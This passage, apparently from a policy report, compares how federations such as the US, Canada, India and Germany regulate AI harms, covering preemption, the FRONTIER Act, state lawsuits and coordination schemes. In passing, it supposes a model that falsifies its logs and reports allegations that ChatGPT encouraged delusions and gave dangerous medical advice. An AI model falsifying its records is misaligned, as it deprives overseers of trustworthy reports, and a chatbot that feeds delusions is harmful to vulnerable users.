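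In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate, but would let them keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including against AI-made abuse images.

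Colorado's experience is less favorable to the case for state laws. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the first broad state law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess the systems' likely effects. The legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court against it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice, which EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

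Colorado's 2024 law therefore protected nobody in its first two years. Federal pressure explains only part of the delay. Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law, and the legislature postponed it months before the executive order. Still, the delay shows one advantage of state law, because a badly drafted national act would have left companies in all fifty states waiting for a rewrite.

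Seven weeks after Colorado replaced its 2024 law, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that laws like the old one are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. If a court accepted the theory, a state rule could be overridden even though Congress had never voted on a replacement.

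### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most serious attempt at a national replacement began as a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have frozen state laws on frontier AI for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia was still criticizing the three-year freeze in December, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption has no end date.

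The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would set national rules that are in some ways stronger than the states'. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts it only if someone is injured. Attorneys general in every state could opt in to receive the reports, so Ohio and Texas would no longer depend on California choosing to share them. They could also sue companies that broke the rules.

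The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states' reporting laws contains. A provisional order could take effect as soon as the company received it and would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No other federal power could then be used to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not repeat its June letter to Anthropic on that ground. The research group LawAI had criticised the government for relying on powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. The new power would be about as fast and have a much clearer legal basis, but it would cover only risks of more than 50 deaths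 or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

Section 9 is the price. It would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
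- regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, without dictating how developers build or release models;
- protect minors from harm by AI systems;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Ten days later, her office had not released the full text. The table applies both versions of the clause to existing and hypothetical state measures.

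| State measure | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's incident reports under SB 53 | Probably displaced | Displaced where weaker |
| A yearly outside audit stricter than the national one | Displaced | Survives |
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Probably survives, as a rule on use | Survives |
| Pennsylvania's suit over the false psychiatrist on Character.AI | Probably survives, as a general law | Survives |
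| Tennessee's requirement that school districts adopt AI policies | Survives | Survives |

The first row is uncertain because California could argue that SB 53, a 2025 law, is not "new." However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the clause's targets.

Suppose the bill is in force, and Ohio passes a law requiring developers to tell the state within 24 hours if anyone steals a frontier model's weights. A company discovers a theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If the federal law is a ceiling, Ohio's law has no effect. The company must tell the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and Ohio learns of the theft from that report if its attorney general has opted in. If the federal law is a floor, both laws apply, and the company must tell Ohio by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It would probably send the Under Secretary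 the same report, so Ohio's stricter rule could bring the national warning forward by two days.

A floor is easy to apply here because a 24-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one. It is harder to apply to a state law that allows 15 days but also covers developers too small for the national rule, because someone would have to decide whether the slower but broader law is "more protective". Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts, which could take years to resolve each one.

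Congress has not been quick so far. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9925 went to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By CCIA's count, state legislatures enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills in 2025, though many laws in such counts are minor.

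### Canada's bill that never became a rule

Canada tried a national law first. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022, inside a larger bill that also rewrote privacy law. Most of the act's duties depended on the meaning of "high-impact" system, which it left to later regulations. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced. The House of Commons sent the bill to committee in April 2023, and that November the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee long amendments that listed high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. The committee was still voting on individual clauses when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, almost 31 months after the bill's introduction. Even if the bill had passed quickly, most of the duties would have had to wait for the regulations, which the government expected to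 take about two years to write.

The division of powers limited whom the bill could cover. Its preventive duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, relied on the federal trade power, so they would not have applied to a Winnipeg firm that built its own hiring tool and used it only in Manitoba. The part based on criminal law had no such limit, and made it an offence to release a system recklessly if its use then caused serious harm. Companies with purely local systems could therefore have been punished after serious harm occurred, but would have had few duties to prevent it.

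The division of powers is harder to blame for the delay, because Parliament did not need the provinces' consent. The bill lost time because the government tied it to a privacy reform, left its central term undefined and rewrote much of it halfway through.

Provinces have filled part of the gap with their own laws. Since September 2023, Québec has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. The applicant in Winnipeg, Manitoba, has neither protection.

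The lost bill would have let the minister order a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. If the final categories had covered Grok's image tool, then in January 2026 the government could have ordered the suspension that the privacy commissioner could only recommend.

### India: national guidelines and state bills

India's national government chose not to propose a general AI law. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures. For binding requirements, it used rules under its information technology act, which the executive can change without a vote in Parliament. The IT ministry published draft rules on labelling AI-made content on 22 October 2025, and the final version took effect nationwide 121 days later, on 20 February 2026, without needing any state's agreement.

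State governments in India have gone further than the national guidelines in some fields. In 2025 Karnataka passed a law that requires ride-hailing and delivery platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. The national guidelines only encourage companies to do this. Karnataka could legislate without waiting for the national government because labour is a concurrent subject.

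Karnataka had a weaker claim to legislate when it drafted a bill on fake news in June 2025. The bill covered misleadingly edited audio and video, with prison terms of up to seven years. The national government has authority over communications and already regulates online platforms, so the courts might have struck the bill down. After an outcry, ministers said the draft was not final. If many states had passed laws like this, it would not have been a gain in speed, because people would have risked prison for the same video in one state and not in the next.

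### Who acted first

| Problem | First government to act | Protection for the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, United States | Virginia, July 2019 | Congress, May 2025 |
| Mental health chatbots, United States | Utah, May 2025 | None |
| Failures of frontier models, United States | California, January 2026 | None |
| Bypass of Anthropic's safeguards, United States | Commerce Department, June 2026 | The same order |
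| Automated decisions by companies, Canada | Québec, September 2023 | None |
| Grok's image tool, India | National IT ministry, January 2026 | The same demand to X |
| Systems that infer emotions at work and school, Germany | European Union, February 2025 | The same ban |

States and provinces acted first wherever the response needed a new statute and the national legislature was slow to pass one. National governments acted first when officials could use an existing power against a particular company. India's IT ministry and the US Commerce Department took days, while Congress took almost six years to follow Virginia. The comparison is therefore partly between executives and legislatures, and a national law that gave an official a standing power would speed up responses more than one that only set out duties.

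The federal law on sexual deepfakes covered every state at once, and state laws gave most Americans some protection while they waited for it. The moratorium the House passed in May 2025 would have removed that kind of state protection. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Illinois could not have enforced its therapy law. About 18 months later, Congress has still not passed a replacement for either law.

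The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of the same problem. Its national reporting duty binds only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 stops states from imposing new duties to report safety incidents on any AI developer. Ohio, for example, might want makers of sepsis-warning software to report dangerous errors after a tool like Epic's missed most of a hospital's sepsis cases. The software would fall far below the national threshold, and if it did not count as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration's rules would not apply either. Ohio could require the hospital to report, as a user of AI, but probably not the company, even though only the company would receive reports from every hospital using the software.

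Timing could leave another gap, because Section 9 has no delayed start date, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their own reporting rules that day, and the national channel might not open until 28 August. During those months, developers would still have to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a company whose model had been falsifying its logs, with nobody yet in danger, might not have to report it to any government.

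## How can governments prepare to act together?

States, provinces and Länder will keep running most of the hospitals, schools and police forces where AI harms appear, whether or not Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. They can save time by agreeing beforehand on who will warn whom, who will decide and who will pay.

| Arrangement | Step it shortens most | What constituent units give up |
|---|---|---|
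| Standing conference of ministers | Deciding | Little, if its decisions do not bind |
| Joint legal action | Collecting evidence and finding lawyers | Some say over arguments and settlements |
| Joint regulator | Deciding | Their own licensing or rule-making |
| Standby law with a trigger | Deciding | The option of waiting |
| Model law | Getting legal authority | Little, unless they cannot amend it later |
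| Data agreement | Learning of the harm | Some control over residents' records |
| Conditional funding | Paying, and preparing in advance | The freedom to refuse without losing money |
| Joint exercise | Whichever step turns out to fail | Staff time |

### Conferences of ministers

Germany set up a Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers (Digitalministerkonferenz) in 2024 for the national and state ministers in charge of digital policy. Its *Digital Agenda 2025* covers far more than AI. A standing conference saves time because ministers already know whom to call. However, *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) points out that this one cannot make binding decisions and relies on the ministers' political will to carry out what they agree. The conference of state premiers had the same weakness during the pandemic.

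In October 2024, Germany's conference of digital ministers, the Digitalministerkonferenz, resolved to "take note of" the EU's AI Act and support uniform rules (*Zusammenwirkungen von Bund und Ländern bei der Durchführung der EU-Verordnung*, 2024). It also warned against too much bureaucracy. A later resolution called for a shared national vision of AI that puts more weight on its opportunities. Such statements take no control away from the Länder (states), but they also don't oblige any of them to act.

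The German Länder were willing to give up control over enforcing the AI Act. In 2025 they asked, through the Bundesrat, for enforcement mainly at EU or national level, according to a reply from the federal government. On 11 June 2026 the national parliament passed the law that puts the act into effect in Germany (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The committee version of the law provides for a federal-Länder committee to coordinate the supervisors (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). Each Land may name a single contact point but does not have to. The digital industry association Bitkom thinks the real test is whether all sixteen Länder apply the law in the same way (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*).

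### Attorneys general who act together

A state attorney general can usually sue a company for deceiving consumers without waiting for a law on AI. The National Association of Attorneys General gives these officials a permanent forum, and joint action lets one office gather evidence for many. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York served a single subpoena on OpenAI in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states.

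Large coalitions of attorneys general have mostly taken the steps that commit their members to the least. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). A month later Kentucky, acting alone, filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida also acted alone when it became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

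Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes a coordinated, bipartisan effort, though seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Each state sued in its own courts under its own consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

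Separate suits let each state control its own case and give the group eight chances of a favourable ruling. If each suit had a 30% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. The real advantage is smaller because the evidence and OpenAI's defences will be much the same in each case. The courts could also order different changes to ChatGPT.

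Eight states have sued OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). One of their requests is for courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This would reach far beyond the states that sued, because OpenAI could not limit a halt in model development to one state, as it could a change to ChatGPT for users in Iowa.

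Lawsuits are slow whether states sue together or alone, and in one comparison the two approaches took about as long. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took Meta to court over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and the company settled only in August 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the settlement included $18 billion and stronger safety measures. New Mexico sued Meta by itself, and its total award reached $942 million in the same month.

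Joint action was much faster when a bankruptcy court set the timetable. Forty attorneys general asked for user protections in the sale of Character.AI only two days after the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the national association supplied bankruptcy lawyers. The coalition set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract the company filed on 5 November. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale.

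In late November the coalition, by then 41 states and the District of Columbia, challenged the planned sale of chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have had to delete users' data on request, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations from the sale, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

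On 2 December the company named a winning bidder and said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Adults' chats will move with the platform. The company did not say whether it excluded minors because of the states' objection, and the court still had to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves it, the exclusion will also protect children in the nine states that never joined the coalition, because there is only one sale.

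The auction took place 50 days after the bankruptcy filing. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had any right to the data behind its models. The states could act within days because they already had investigations and a lawsuit under way, but they could not get more time to find out what the company was selling.

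Canadian provinces can also act together. In 2018, British Columbia sued opioid companies on behalf of every government in Canada that had paid for treatment, under a provincial law that let the others opt out. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that law in November 2024. A similar law for AI harms would let a province with experienced lawyers sue on behalf of provinces without them. British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in September 2026.

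### Joint regulators

A joint regulator requires a larger commitment from its members, because each hands part of its power to a common office. Canada spent years trying to build one for securities, such as shares and bonds, which each province regulates separately. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a national takeover of the field but suggested that governments cooperate. Ontario, British Columbia and the national government agreed on a joint regulator in 2013, and four more provinces and Yukon joined later. Under the plan, each participating province or territory would pass the same act, Parliament would pass a separate act on crimes and risks to the whole financial system, and a council of ministers would oversee a single authority.

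Québec challenged the plan for a shared Canadian securities regulator and won in its own Court of Appeal, but in November 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the plan. The court dismissed the objection that provincial legislatures would be handing their lawmaking power to the council of ministers, because each legislature could still reject any change the council proposed. Québec and Alberta still stayed out, and the office preparing the launch stopped work in March 2021, after more than seven years of negotiation had failed to produce a single regulatory decision.

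The provinces meanwhile had a more modest arrangement that worked, a "passport" system in which a company deals mainly with its home province's regulator and that regulator's decisions take effect automatically in the others. Ontario never joined, but the other provinces accept its regulator's decisions. Companies get much of the speed of a single regulator, and each province keeps its own.

Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, created a joint regulator for online gambling, which crosses state borders as easily as a chatbot does. Their treaty took effect in July 2021, and the new authority in Halle assumed full responsibility in January 2023. It probably helped that the subject was narrow and the Länder already had jurisdiction over it. The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models, so a joint AI authority would be most useful for systems that the Länder buy themselves, such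 as grading software.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

With a standby law, a government decides on a measure in advance, and the measure starts when a specified event occurs. Germany's emergency brake, for example, took effect once infections passed a threshold. In a federation, one government's decision can trigger another's. Under the Uniform Controlled Substances Act, a model law for American states, a state agency must restrict a new drug 30 days after the national government does, unless the agency objects.

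Ontario could adopt a faster version for the faulty dosing tool described earlier. Its law might require every public hospital to stop using an AI tool within 24 hours of a Health Canada recall unless the provincial minister objects. The province would still make the final decision, but hospitals would be protected if the minister did nothing.

Such laws depend on a trigger that officials can check. A recall is easy to verify, but it comes only after a national regulator has noticed the problem. A threshold for "serious harm" might start the measure sooner, but officials could spend days arguing over whether a case had reached it. A false alarm also does more harm when nobody has to confirm the problem first, particularly if hospitals have no other way of doing the work.

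### Model laws and India's Article 252

Model laws and guidance save drafting time, and governments can adopt them fastest when no legislature has to vote. In December 2023 American insurance commissioners agreed on a model bulletin about insurers' use of AI, and about half of the states had issued it within two years. Statutes can take far longer. California's law requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data took effect in July 2003. Every other state eventually copied it, but the last of these laws, South Dakota's, did not take effect until July 2018.

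Article 252 of India's constitution lets two or more states get a shared law without waiting for the rest. If their legislatures pass resolutions asking for it, Parliament may legislate for them on a subject normally reserved to the states, such as police or hospitals. Other states can adopt the act later by resolution. Parliament used Article 252 to pass the Clinical Establishments Act of 2010, which sets minimum standards for hospitals and clinics. The act took effect in four states and most of the territories in 2012, and more than a decade later fewer than half of India's 28 states had joined.

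States that use Article 252 give up more than those that copy a model text, because only Parliament can then amend or repeal the act, and again only at the states' request. In 1999 Parliament repealed a 1976 act that limited urban landholdings, but Maharashtra, where Mumbai is, adopted the repeal only in 2007. This is a serious drawback for an AI law that may need rewriting every year. A short act would suit the procedure better, such as one that let state health departments suspend a tool and left the details to regulations.

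### Data agreements, portable compliance and money

Governments can also agree before a crisis on what information they will share with each other. An agreement on AI incidents would need a reporting deadline and a settled list of facts to report, both of which Canada's agreement on disease data lacked. It would also need a contact who is available at night and rules on who else may see the report. Whittington and colleagues add that different privacy laws make sharing harder, and lawyers can work through those differences more calmly before an emergency.

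Under Germany's new law on AI supervision, the Federal Network Agency will keep a register of high-risk AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Supervisors can consult it for the systems they oversee. Public bodies of the German states do not have to register, so in an emergency the national agency might not know which of them use the same faulty system.

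*Canada's AI Coordination Gap* (Naglie, 2026) is a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank that takes no position on it. The memo proposes a national baseline of core protections, with compliance that companies can carry from one province to another. Provinces would use the same templates for risk assessments and incident reports, and would recognise each other's approvals when buying AI systems. Naglie wants to spare small firms the cost of meeting ten sets of requirements, but the shared templates would also speed up warnings, because officials in Halifax could compare a report from Vancouver with their own.

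Portable approval has a risk that the memo does not address. If every province accepted Alberta's approval of a hospital tool, a mistake in Alberta would spread across the country faster than it does now. A suspension in one province would therefore need to trigger at least a review in all the others.

Naglie would give the job to the Committee on Internal Trade, on which the national, provincial and territorial governments already sit. He concedes that such bodies often "drift into process" without political backing, and suggests making some national funding conditional on provinces aligning their rules. American experience suggests that this works, at least for simple rules. Every state had met the drinking-age condition on highway money by 1988, four years after Congress set it. Data theft laws, which had no funding attached, took 15 years to reach all fifty states, though the comparison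 is imperfect because changing one number in a law is easier than writing a new one. Governments also have to set conditions long before the harm, because cutting off a province's money during a crisis mostly hurts the people they want to protect.

### Exercises with AI companies

Exercises can reveal jurisdictional gaps before anyone gets hurt, but governments then have to close them. In 2019 the US health department and twelve states rehearsed their response to a fictional flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and states struggling to get supplies. Both problems recurred during the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020, when governors bid against each other for ventilators.

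National governments have begun holding exercises on AI. The US cybersecurity agency held two with AI companies in 2024, and in January 2025 published a guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, helped host a workshop on five possible AI futures up to 2030, according to AI Governance Tracker's *AI and National Security*. Provinces and states also need to take part in these exercises, because a federation's response depends on the governments that run hospitals and schools.

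Companies need to take part in exercises because they know things about their systems that officials cannot work out for themselves. Before the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, a half-day exercise could have shown officials that Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners. It might also have led hospitals to ask for a few hours' warning. However, companies would be describing their weak points to outsiders, so they will probably be franker in small exercises than in large ones.

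### Unequal capacity and the price of agreement

All these arrangements depend on members being able to do their part. In May 2026 the Forum of Federations brought 17 experts from nine countries to Washington to discuss AI in federations, and Whittington and colleagues summarise their conclusions. Rich constituent units have the staff, data and infrastructure to develop their own AI policies, but others cannot keep up. In Brazil, Goiás has passed its own AI laws while some other states have barely started. National governments write strategies that constituent units have to carry out, often without enough staff or money, and a state or province that dislikes the strategy may ignore it. The experts pointed to this gap between strategy and delivery in Pakistan, Ethiopia and Brazil.

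The evidence on government capacity comes from discussion rather than measurement, and it deals mostly with how governments adopt AI. The finding probably applies even more to harms, since a government that struggles to buy an AI system will also struggle to investigate one. Pooling capacity helps. In *Ein Zukunftsbund für Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026), the German Länder of Baden-Württemberg, Hessen and Nordrhein-Westfalen declared their intention to build a shared AI platform for their administrations. These are among the largest Länder, however, and the small ones need the help more. American states already lend each other staff in disasters under an agreement that could also cover software specialists.

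Sceptics reply that coordination itself takes time and lowers standards to whatever every member will accept. They have a point when agreement must be unanimous. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all ten Canadian provinces would accept it 35% of the time, all sixteen German Länder 19% of the time, and all fifty US states about 0.5% of the time. Drafters therefore weaken the text until nobody objects. If only two-thirds had to agree, the Länder would pass the same proposal more than 99% of the time, but up to five of them would have to apply a rule they had voted against.

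Governments can avoid that choice by letting a few members start and others join later, as Article 252 does. This limits delay, though people in places that never join stay unprotected. It also doesn't have to weaken the rules. New York and Illinois copied much of California's reporting law but set a far shorter deadline, which they could do because each legislature voted on its own text without needing California's agreement.
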